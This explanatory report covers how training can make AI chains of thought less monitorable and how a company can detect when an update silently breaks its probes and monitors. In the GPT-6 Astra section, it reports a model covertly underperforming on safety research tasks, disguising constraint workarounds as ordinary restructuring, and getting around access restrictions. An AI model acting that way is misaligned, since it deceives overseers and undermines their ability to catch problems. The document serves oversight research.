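In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that graded its recent models during training had received those models' chains of thought as well as their answers. It found the errors by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the samples. The safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft and wrote an assessment of the evidence, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

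To look for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose to see how much grading it takes to change various properties of the reasoning. The amounts it tried did not change them, and in all but one experiment it graded more samples than it had accidentally graded for any released model.

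Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. It says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. But it describes a kind of damage that the tests would miss. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those. Since 1.5% of all samples were affected, that would be 15 samples in a million. If graders with slightly different prompts already disagree 3% of the time, comparing them can't reveal such a small effect. The monitorability score wouldn't change either if the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

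Fifteen samples in a million could still be enough to teach a model something, because commercial training runs are so large. Redwood Research guesses that this run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning affected even 1% of the scores in the exposed part, that would be up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's deliberate experiments covered more samples than the accident, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and rare admissions might disappear faster than those properties change.

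Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident taught the models to suppress such remarks. If it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence about the models' aims. The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, which supports some of its claims with evidence it didn't share, so it gives readers who suspect selective reporting no reason to be convinced.

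Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a larger exposure, in which a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected office tasks, tasks performed through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the final model's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible.

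The document also describes a slower route, through training transcripts. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. This habit could therefore persist in later models whose own graders were never shown the reasoning.

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely. It relies on a weaker claim, that a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning about something its text doesn't legibly mention. This claim is supported for mathematics by a test in which researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved problems just as well, so it was not storing information in the exact wording.

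In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed because priorities were unclear. Redwood Research argues that somebody who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. At a rate of 0.01%, though, 100 inputs would have only about a 1% chance of including any.

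An automatic check could cover far more samples. Engineers would change only the reasoning in a stored sample, score it again and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most such errors would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works. Redwood also praised OpenAI in that article for apparently having avoided the problem, shortly before OpenAI found it in a scan, so a company that reports no exposure may not have checked.

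Accidental grading of the reasoning may not even be the main influence on it. Redwood Research's article includes a guess that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. Training on answers would then shape the reasoning too. Redwood's review of OpenAI likewise suggests that this spillover could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning is worthwhile but won't be enough to stop training from changing it.

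### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information.

Most of the decline comes from Astra's shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly empty. Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test at medium reasoning effort. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed, and on three tests it largely closed once the reasoning was long enough.

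On two other tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one, the model had to make a diagnosis from medical data, which sometimes included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave seemed independent of that opinion. The other test used impossible coding tasks. When the reasoning was short, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

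Monitors that read only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, but monitors that read everything, including its reasoning, generally did worse. The clearer actions therefore did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

Over the same period, the model's measured behaviour improved. In a test at maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. Spillover would produce this combination of better behaviour and less revealing reasoning, but so many things changed between the two models that it is only weak evidence of spillover.

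OpenAI has not identified the cause. In a related change, controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the rise in controllability.

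Neither statement settles why the reasoning got shorter. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before they write each token of reasoning. That change could make the reasoning sparser even if it didn't affect controllability. Even without direct grading, training could have put indirect pressure on the reasoning, because it penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions. To test for spillover, OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training without those penalties, or with a remedy such as reward targeting, and compare the reasoning.

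Greater ability may explain much of the decline without any spillover, because a model that needs to write less probably will write less, whether or not anyone has corrected its behaviour. Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of the tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with this ability.

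A problem can also escape a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi) quotes an OpenAI report on coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the task as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the underperformance in real work, where most of the affected sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors raised no alarm.

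OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks Astra may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly, and he warns that misalignment could become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. A half-hearted answer with nothing unusual in the reasoning is harder to count than an open refusal. The coding comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's training against refusals caused Astra's behaviour, though OpenAI does report that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

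## How can a changed signal be detected before anyone relies on it?

A company can catch many of these changes by running the same stored inputs through the old and new versions of its model before release. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have mostly tried separately and applies them to the company with the over-cautious chatbot.

### Listing the signals and storing the inputs

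The company first lists everything that reads the model, including probes, searches of the chain of thought and behavioural tests. For each one it records the layer, the prompt format, the threshold and what an alarm triggers. Searching for code that loads activations or output logs should reveal some uses that nobody declared. Amulet and the steering forecasts can suggest further properties to measure, the monitorability tests cover written reasoning, and Duan's predictions help decide which probes to test first. Testing one probe doesn't replace testing another, though. Duan found that probes reading the model's responses lost at least as much AUROC as probes reading prompts.

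Next, the company stores a reference set of ordinary benign requests like those the chatbot receives, safe requests that sound harmful, and labelled harmful requests sorted by category. None of these requests should appear in the training data for the fix or the probe. Exact matching misses slightly altered copies, so Shire and Kim grouped near-duplicates in their second phase and kept each group on one side of the split.

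Before testing the fix, engineers should confirm that they measure no change when nothing has changed. Shire and Kim did this with an untrained adapter, whose activations matched the original model's exactly at all 17 layers they checked. Some of their early readings came from different types of graphics processor, so they repeated them on a single type, and none of their registered verdicts changed.

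An update can change the prompt format along with the weights. The Llama 3.1 chat model, for instance, adds a default block of system text to each prompt, which its predecessor did not. If a reading changes after such an update, engineers can run the new weights with the old format to find out whether the weights or the format caused the change.

### Alarm rates, then detection

The company keeps the probe and threshold fixed, runs the benign prompts through both versions of the model, and counts the alarms. If it has only a few hundred prompts, the estimated-rate check is more reliable than the count. It also needs to count alarms separately for safe prompts that sound harmful, because their alarm rate can double while the rate on ordinary prompts barely changes.

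The company then measures the detection rate for each category at the same threshold. Suppose it has 100 harmful prompts in each of five categories, and the probe detects 70% in each. If detection falls to 40% for malware requests alone, the overall rate falls only to 64%, which could look like a modest general decline.

Shire and Kim deliberately trained updates to lower the scores of one category of harm, to test whether aggregate checks would miss the change. For one of the three categories tested, three of five training runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all three of those runs, but they designed it after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

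### Separating a broken probe from a changed model

If the frozen probe does worse, the company trains a new one on the updated model and tests both on examples that neither has seen. It should also train a new probe on the old model with the same number of labels. If both new probes do equally badly, a shortage of labels is a more likely cause than erasure.

The company needs to measure behaviour without using the monitor, because a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour persists, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* warns. It can collect both versions' answers to the harmful prompts, shuffle them, and have people grade them without knowing which version wrote each one. A separate language model can grade more answers, with people checking a sample.

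| Frozen probe on the new model | New probe | Graded behaviour | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, wrong alarm rate | Ranks well | Unchanged | The scores moved | Reset the threshold |
| Ranks badly | Ranks well | Unchanged | Drift | Retrain or realign the probe, then set the threshold |
| Ranks badly | Ranks badly | Unchanged | Erasure, or a property that a linear probe can't read | Use another kind of monitor |
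| Works as before | Works as before | Worse | The fix weakened the model's refusals | Change the fix |

Real results will often fit more than one of these rows. After a repair, the company has to count alarms again on prompts it did not use for the repair.

### Why the comparison needs a control update

Comparing the old and new versions shows that a reading changed, but not which part of the fix changed it. Fine-tuning has side effects even when the data is ordinary. Shire and Kim cite research in which training on benign datasets such as Alpaca weakened models' safety training. So the company should also fine-tune a second copy of the old model by the same amount on neutral data and run the reference set through it.

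Suppose the fix raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. If the control raises it to 2.8%, almost any fine-tuning would have caused most of the increase, and rewriting the examples about refusals would help little. If the control raises it only to 1.1%, the content of the fix is probably the cause, and different examples might avoid the problem. Whatever the control shows, the threshold needs resetting before the monitor is safe to use, because the false-alarm rate is now 3%.

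The control should match the fix in the number and length of examples, the training steps, the learning rate and the layers trained. Even then, the two runs may shift the model's activations by different amounts. In Shire and Kim's comparison, 25 steps of safety training shifted the average benign activation nearly twice as far as 25 steps on Alpaca. A second control, trained until its activations had shifted as far as the fix's, would help separate the direction of the shift from its size.

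Some releases combine several changes, and each needs its own control. If the company also quantises the chatbot, it can test a version that is only quantised. Bakker and Louizos did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and average AUROC changed by less than half a point. Fine-tuning on 256 refusal examples lowered AUROC by 8.1 points for standard probes, so in that case an engineer could have ruled out quantisation as the main cause of the drop.

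One control run can be unusual by chance. Duan trained more safety adapters independently and found similar losses, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the results. A company that wants to know whether a type of fix is safe for its monitors needs several runs of both the fix and the control. To approve a particular version for release, it has to test that version.

### How many prompts are enough?

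Suppose the company wants to notice a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of noticing a real rise of that size. If it uses different prompts for the two versions, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version.

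Running the same prompts through both versions usually reduces the number. A prompt that both versions flag, or that neither flags, tells the company nothing about the difference. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. Let b be the share of prompts that only the new version flags, and c the share that only the old one flags. Then

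n ≈ [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

In each row below, the alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%:

| Old alarms that remain | Newly flagged (b) | No longer flagged (c) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0% | about 780 |
| Half | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,570 |
| Only as many as chance would give | 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,300 |

In the top row, 780 prompts would produce about eight new alarms. Six new alarms with none lost would already be statistically significant, since the chance of six changes all going one way is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. The company can't know beforehand which row applies, so planning for 2,300 prompts is safer.

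Harmful prompts are scarcer, but the changes worth noticing on them are larger. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in one category takes about 350 prompts per version if each version gets a separate sample, or about 75 if both get the same prompts and every change is a loss. The category sets of 47 to 99 prompts that Shire and Kim used are therefore near the minimum for detecting a fall of that size.

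A company that tests many signals will get false findings. If it tests 20 unchanged signals at the 5% significance level, it should expect one false finding, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Testing each signal at 0.25% keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed from 2,300 to about 4,400. This threshold is stricter than necessary when signals tend to move together. Rerunning only the signals that seemed to change, on fresh prompts, takes less testing.

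A signal may have changed even if a test finds no significant difference. If each version flags 1% of 2,300 separate prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen by half. With 100,000 prompts per version, a rise from 1% to 1.1% would be statistically significant but probably harmless. The company should decide how large a change matters before it sees the results.

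### Looking for changes without choosing a signal

All of these tests work only for signals that somebody has thought to test. Another approach is to compare the two models' activations directly to find what has changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

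They then turned the average difference into words using two techniques. The first inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model output the corresponding tokens. The second adds it to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions. For a model trained on baking documents, the first technique produced "Culinary", and the second made the model mention cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

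An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 chances.

The traces were weaker when the training data was less uniform. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents, and 4,000 web texts were enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average result was no longer better than naming the general subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

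So the method should work best on a crude fix and could easily miss a well-designed one, in which developers mixed examples about refusals with ordinary instructions. The study didn't test probes, so it is unknown whether mixed data protects a frozen probe to the same degree. The absence of a readable trace is therefore not evidence that the probe still works.

If engineers measure the average difference on the benign reference prompts, at the layer and position a linear probe reads, the dot product of that difference with the probe's weights w equals the average change in the probe's score. One stored vector therefore gives the average shift for every linear probe that reads that layer and position. It doesn't give the change in spread, which Shire and Kim found also matters for the alarm rate.

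### Four ways to modify safety training

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, takes a middle course between testing a particular monitor and searching for any change at all. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner for models whose safety training someone may have weakened. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts, such as asking how to build an explosive device at home or a birdhouse at home. For each concept, it finds the direction between the average harmful and the average benign activation, and computes

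separation = (average harmful score − average benign score) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical. If a trusted original is available, the scanner also compares the two models. The cosine similarity between their directions must exceed 0.8, and the separation must differ by less than 20%. Messenger describes four classes of modification:

| Class | Example | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Answers to harmful prompts |
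|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.69 | No stable match | 75% |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | A modified Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33, down from 5.67 | Cosine 0.55 | 93% |
| Direction rotated, separation kept | A modified Gemma-2-9B | 4.54, down from 4.66 | Cosine 0.83 | 100% |
| Behaviour changed, activations much the same | DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

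Messenger tested each of 14 models using separation limits set on the other 13, and the scanner put 10 in the right category. Two of the four errors may be faults in the labels. One of these involved an official Mistral chat model that answered 95% of harmful prompts, so there was some reason to classify it as critical. The other two errors, on the Gemma and DarkIdol models, were real misses.

Messenger reports that the comparison with the original catches the Gemma model. But at the layer the scanner would normally choose, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The model fails only if the scanner also counts other layers, where the similarity dropped as low as 0.70.

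The measurements are also imprecise, because 16 pairs are very few. In 26 of 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger explains the first class by saying that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and benign requests separately. But Lee and colleagues found that base models separate them almost as well as chat models do. Messenger's pairs share much of their wording, which may make them harder to separate.

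DarkIdol is the most important case for the company. It answers nearly all harmful requests, yet the separation was not low at any layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth. A fix for false refusals that went too far could also make a model answer harmful requests without lowering the separation, and the company could detect this only from the graded answers.

### Shared feature dictionaries

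A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations with one list of features, and each feature i has a direction in each model, dᵢ(old) and dᵢ(new). The lengths of these directions show whether a feature belongs to one model or both:

Rᵢ = |dᵢ(old)| / (|dᵢ(old)| + |dᵢ(new)|)

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 0 means that only the new model has it. A small fix contributes so little to the total activation that an ordinary crosscoder tends to leave it out and use its features for what the models have in common.

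Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a training term that rewards predicting them. They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. In all ten, it found a feature that induced or suppressed the trained behaviour when used for steering, while the best older crosscoder succeeded with six. The researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes a relevant feature easier to recognise than it would be after an unexpected side effect.

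They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature had a ratio between about 0.49 and 0.51, so the method didn't produce a false difference. But identical copies are the easiest control. A copy fine-tuned on neutral data would test whether the method can distinguish the effects of a fix from those of training in general.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, which matters if the company replaces its chatbot with an unrelated model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they hadn't known to look for. But most of the features their method assigned to only one model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only two of three training runs. In preliminary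 experiments, the method also worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is closer to what an operator needs after a fix.

*SharedSAE* (2026) keeps one dictionary frozen and adapts new models to it, so that people don't have to relabel the features for each model. Its experiments show that the tested models can share a dictionary, but not why they can or whether the next model will fit. An operator can use any of these dictionaries to list possible changes, but would still have to test each change with both steering and the reference set.

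### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may detect a property through something that merely accompanies it, such as formal wording in harmful requests. Some researchers therefore want a necessity check as well as a test of accuracy. They remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

with w scaled to length 1. If the model then refuses less, they conclude that it was using what the probe reads. If nothing changes, they conclude that the probe reads something the model doesn't need.

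Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because removing one direction doesn't remove the information. Suppose a model stores the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero changes the model's behaviour if the rest of the model used it, but not if the rest used the second number. In both cases h becomes (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number.

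Jiang tested this on small models trained to track the state of a sequence. In a transformer that counted how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. On two other tasks, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would suggest the models hardly used the information.

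Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until probes could no longer find the information or the process reached a limit. On those same two tasks, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. They lost at most 4% when the same number of random directions were removed. So the small effect of removing one direction had led to the wrong conclusion.

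The stronger test is harder to apply to a chatbot. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of Jiang's 16 attempts removed the information completely, even after deleting up to 256 directions. In the bracket task, deleting 100 of 128 directions did serious damage even when those directions were chosen at random. The test also covers only information that a linear probe can read.

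The necessity check matters less for the company's probe for harmful requests, because that probe only has to classify requests correctly, and it can do so using features that don't affect whether the chatbot refuses. The check matters more for a probe meant to reveal the model's own intentions, or for a direction that the company also uses for steering. Even then, passing the check doesn't show that the threshold is right or the reading accurate.

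The single-direction version could still help engineers compare the old model with the new one. If removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in the old model but has no effect in the new one, the link between that direction and refusal has changed, and engineers should find out why. They would need to remove random directions as a control, and train a new probe to check whether any information had been lost.

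### Changes that these checks can miss

A reference set reveals only changes on inputs like those it contains. If none of 2,300 benign prompts produces a certain failure, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, or roughly 130 of the company's 99,000 benign requests a week. A failure limited to one language or an unusual kind of file could be common among those inputs and still never appear in the test.

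Grading the answers doesn't help if the model recognises the reference prompts as a test and behaves differently in ordinary use. The control update may not expose this either, because the fix can make the model more likely to recognise the test while training on neutral data doesn't, or vice versa. Fresh prompts from real traffic reduce the problem, but the company has to label them first.

Some properties have no independent measure. If a probe for dishonesty gives lower scores after a fix, the company can check whether the model's factual answers are true, but it often can't check whether the model believed them. A newly trained probe would need labels for honest and dishonest answers, and if those labels are wrong in the same way for both versions of the model, the old and new probes can agree and both be wrong.

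## How far do comparisons with coupled hardware apply to neural networks?

In a factory, switching on a motor can disturb a nearby sensor, and retuning one controller can upset another. Engineers have methods for predicting and preventing the effects of such coupling. Some of the mathematics also applies to neural networks, but most of the guarantees don't, mainly because training can change the coupling itself.

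### Neighbouring wires and shared returns

Crosstalk is an unwanted signal that one conductor causes in another. Two neighbouring wires act as a weak capacitor, so a changing voltage on one drives a small current into the other. A changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any loop of wire it passes through. Moving the wires apart or shielding them reduces both effects.

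A shared ground causes errors in a different way. Current must return to its supply, and several devices often share the return path. Suppose a motor and a temperature sensor share a return wire with a resistance of 0.05 Ω. When the motor draws 2 A, the voltage across the wire shifts the sensor's ground by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 V. If the sensor's output changes by 10 mV per degree, its reading is wrong by 10 degrees, although the temperature hasn't changed and the sensor isn't faulty.

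The motor's effect is like adding a constant vector to a model's activations, which shifts every score of a linear probe by the same amount. If the motor and sensor share a power supply, the effect can instead be like rescaling the activations. For example, if the motor lowers a 5 V supply by 0.1 V, a sensor whose output is proportional to its supply voltage reads 2% low.

Of the fixes, steering most resembles the motor. Adding a steering vector shifts the score of a linear probe reading the activations at that same point by a fixed amount. Doubling the vector doubles the shift, and switching the steering off removes it. The effect on a probe several layers later is less simple, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Fine-tuning resembles the motor even less, because it can change the activations differently from one prompt to the next, and its changes to the weights remain after training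 ends.

### Control loops that disturb each other

A control loop measures a quantity and adjusts an input, such as a valve's position, to keep that quantity on target. Two loops interact when each one's input also affects the quantity the other controls.

The textbook chapter *Interaction* gives an example with two inputs and two outputs. When the second controller is off, raising the first input by 1 eventually raises the first output by 1. When the second controller is on with strength k, the same increase changes the first output by (1 − k)/(1 + k). This change is 0.11 when k is 0.8 and −0.23 when k is 1.6. In the latter case, the first controller pushes its output the wrong way and makes errors grow, although its own settings have not changed.

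In 1966 the control engineer Edgar Bristol proposed a simple measure of this problem. Write Kᵢⱼ for the eventual change in output i when input j rises by 1. If the second controller holds its own output perfectly constant, it has to answer a change u in the first input by changing the second input by −(K21/K22)u. The first output then changes by (K11 − K12K21/K22)u instead of K11u. Bristol's relative gain is the ratio of the two:

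λ = 1 / (1 − K12K21/(K11K22))

When λ is 1, the second loop makes no difference to the first. When λ is between 0 and 1, the second loop strengthens the first input's effect. It weakens that effect when λ is above 1 and reverses it when λ is below 0. In the chapter's example, K12 is 2 and the other three gains are 1, so λ is −1.

Engineers use the measure to decide which input should control which output. In an example from the textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a machine mixes sugar and water into a soft drink that should be 20% sugar. Extra sugar raises the total flow by 1 and the sugar fraction by 0.4, while the same amount of extra water raises the flow by 1 and lowers the fraction by 0.1. Using sugar to control the flow gives a relative gain of 0.2, and using water gives 0.8, so water should control the flow and sugar should control the fraction.

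### A table of fixes against signals

A company could draw up a similar table for its chatbot. Suppose one team trains it to make fewer false refusals and another trains it to give fewer harmful answers, with these invented effects:

| | One round of training against false refusals | One round of training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | −10 points | +8 points |
| Harmful answers | +4 points | −5 points |

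The relative gain is 1/(1 − 32/50), or about 2.8. If the second team always brings harmful answers back to their old rate, a round of the first team's training lowers false refusals by 3.6 points instead of 10. The relative gain doesn't depend on the units of the inputs or outputs, which helps when one input is measured in training steps and another in steering vector strength.

But the measure fails for the problem that matters most here. Suppose the company trains the chatbot to refuse less, then resets its probe's threshold to keep the alarm rate constant. The training moves the alarm rate, but moving the threshold doesn't change what the chatbot refuses. One of the two cross terms is zero, so λ is exactly 1, the value engineers read as no interaction. *Multivariable Feedback Control* states this limit plainly: the relative gain measures two-way interaction only. A fix that silently shifts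 a probe's score is a one-way effect. (If the company blocks whatever the probe flags, the threshold does affect how many safe requests fail, and λ can differ from 1.)

An operator therefore needs the plain entry in the table, which is the change in each reading per fix. Ong and colleagues' steering experiments produced a large table of this kind. Relative gains could add information there, because many of the behaviours affect each other. Where two behaviours do so with opposite signs, the product K12K21 is negative and λ lies between 0 and 1. Holding one constant by steering would then make steering the other more powerful.

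Even for two-way effects, the formula requires as many inputs as outputs, and a company may have three fixes and twenty signals. Engineers often extend it to non-square tables with a substitute for the matrix inverse, but *On the Relative Gain Array (RGA) with Singular and Rectangular Matrices* (2018) argues that their confidence in the extended version is unjustified. *A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013) notes that Bristol also assumed a linearised process that doesn't change over time. A table measured on one version of a chatbot may therefore be wrong for the next.

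The same uncertainty affects decoupling, in which engineers combine inputs so that only one output changes. In the invented table, 2.8 rounds of the first training and 2.2 of the second would together lower false refusals by 10 points and leave harmful answers unchanged. If one round of the first training lowered false refusals in later versions by 6.4 points instead of 10, no combination of the two could change one rate without changing the other. *Multivariable Feedback Control* advises against decoupling where relative gains are large, typically 5 to 10 or more, because small errors in the inputs then have large effects.

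### Redundant parts that fail together

Engineers protect important measurements by installing several sensors and using the majority reading. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the system fails if two or more do. If the failures are independent, the system has about a 0.03% chance of failing that year. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or the loss of a shared power supply. The system's chance of failing rises to about 0.12%, roughly four times as high, although each sensor is as reliable as before.

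The concept of common-cause failure, in which one event makes several redundant parts fail together, applies well to a set of probes on one chatbot. A company could train three probes on different examples and raise an alarm when two agree. This would protect it against one badly trained probe, but an update to the chatbot changes the activations that all three read. If the update lowers their scores together, the alarm may not go off when it should.

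Some protection remains if the probes read quite different directions, as Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes did. Reliability engineers estimate the share of common-cause failures from records of many similar installations. The equivalent for probes would be to count how often several monitors on one model fail in the same update. Shire and Kim's 18 main measurements can't be used for this because each followed a single probe.

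Using different kinds of monitor is safer than using copies of one kind, but a probe, a behavioural test and a search of the chain of thought all depend on the chatbot's weights, so multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the chance that one fix disables them all.

### Crosstalk in an associative memory

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes an early neural network made of on-off units that can recover a whole stored pattern from part of it. All the patterns share one set of connections, and the crosstalk between them is an exact term in an equation.

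The arithmetic is easiest if each unit has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, multiply the values of every pair of units and add the product to the connection between them. Suppose N units store n patterns and the network is in pattern 1. Then

input to unit i = (N − 1) × (its value in pattern 1) + crosstalk

The crosstalk is a sum over the other patterns. Each contributes its value for unit i, multiplied by its overlap with pattern 1 on the remaining units. If the patterns are random, the overlaps are small and vary in sign, and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √((n − 1)/(N − 1)) times the signal. For n = 10 patterns in N = 100 units, that is √(9/99), or about 0.3. The input has the wrong sign only if the crosstalk is opposite in sign to the signal and larger, which happens for roughly one unit in 2,200.

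Hopfield mostly used the values 0 and 1, which make the crosstalk larger, about 0.42 of the signal. He calculated a 0.91% chance of an error in any one unit, so about 40% of the patterns should have been free of errors, but in his simulation 60% were. With 15 patterns, about half the memories settled into states with fewer than five errors, while the rest ended up far from where they started. Adding patterns beyond the network's capacity eventually makes all the patterns irretrievable, including those it had stored successfully.

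Storing a pattern changes the connections by the product of two vectors, just as a gradient step changes the weights of a single layer. In both cases, the disturbance to another pattern depends on how much the two patterns overlap. The comparison with crosstalk therefore has a mathematical basis, but the resemblance to wires is limited because the distance between units has no effect. Crosstalk between patterns vanishes only if they are perpendicular, so it can't be reduced by moving units apart.

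### The same term in current language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a similar term for language models whose facts developers correct by editing the weights. The editing methods they studied treat one matrix in a layer as a memory. The activation for a subject, such as a person's name, is a key k, and the vector the matrix produces from it is a value. An edit gives one key a new value. After a series of edits, the value for some other subject j has changed by

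Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i made to its own subject's value, and C is a matrix that describes how the keys usually vary. Dividing by C reduces the influence of components that most keys have in common. The edit doesn't change subject j's value if p is 0, and changes it as much as the edited subject's value if p is 1.

They computed p for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 models, the newest being Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. In the first layer of four of the models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a p of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, though different companies make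 them.

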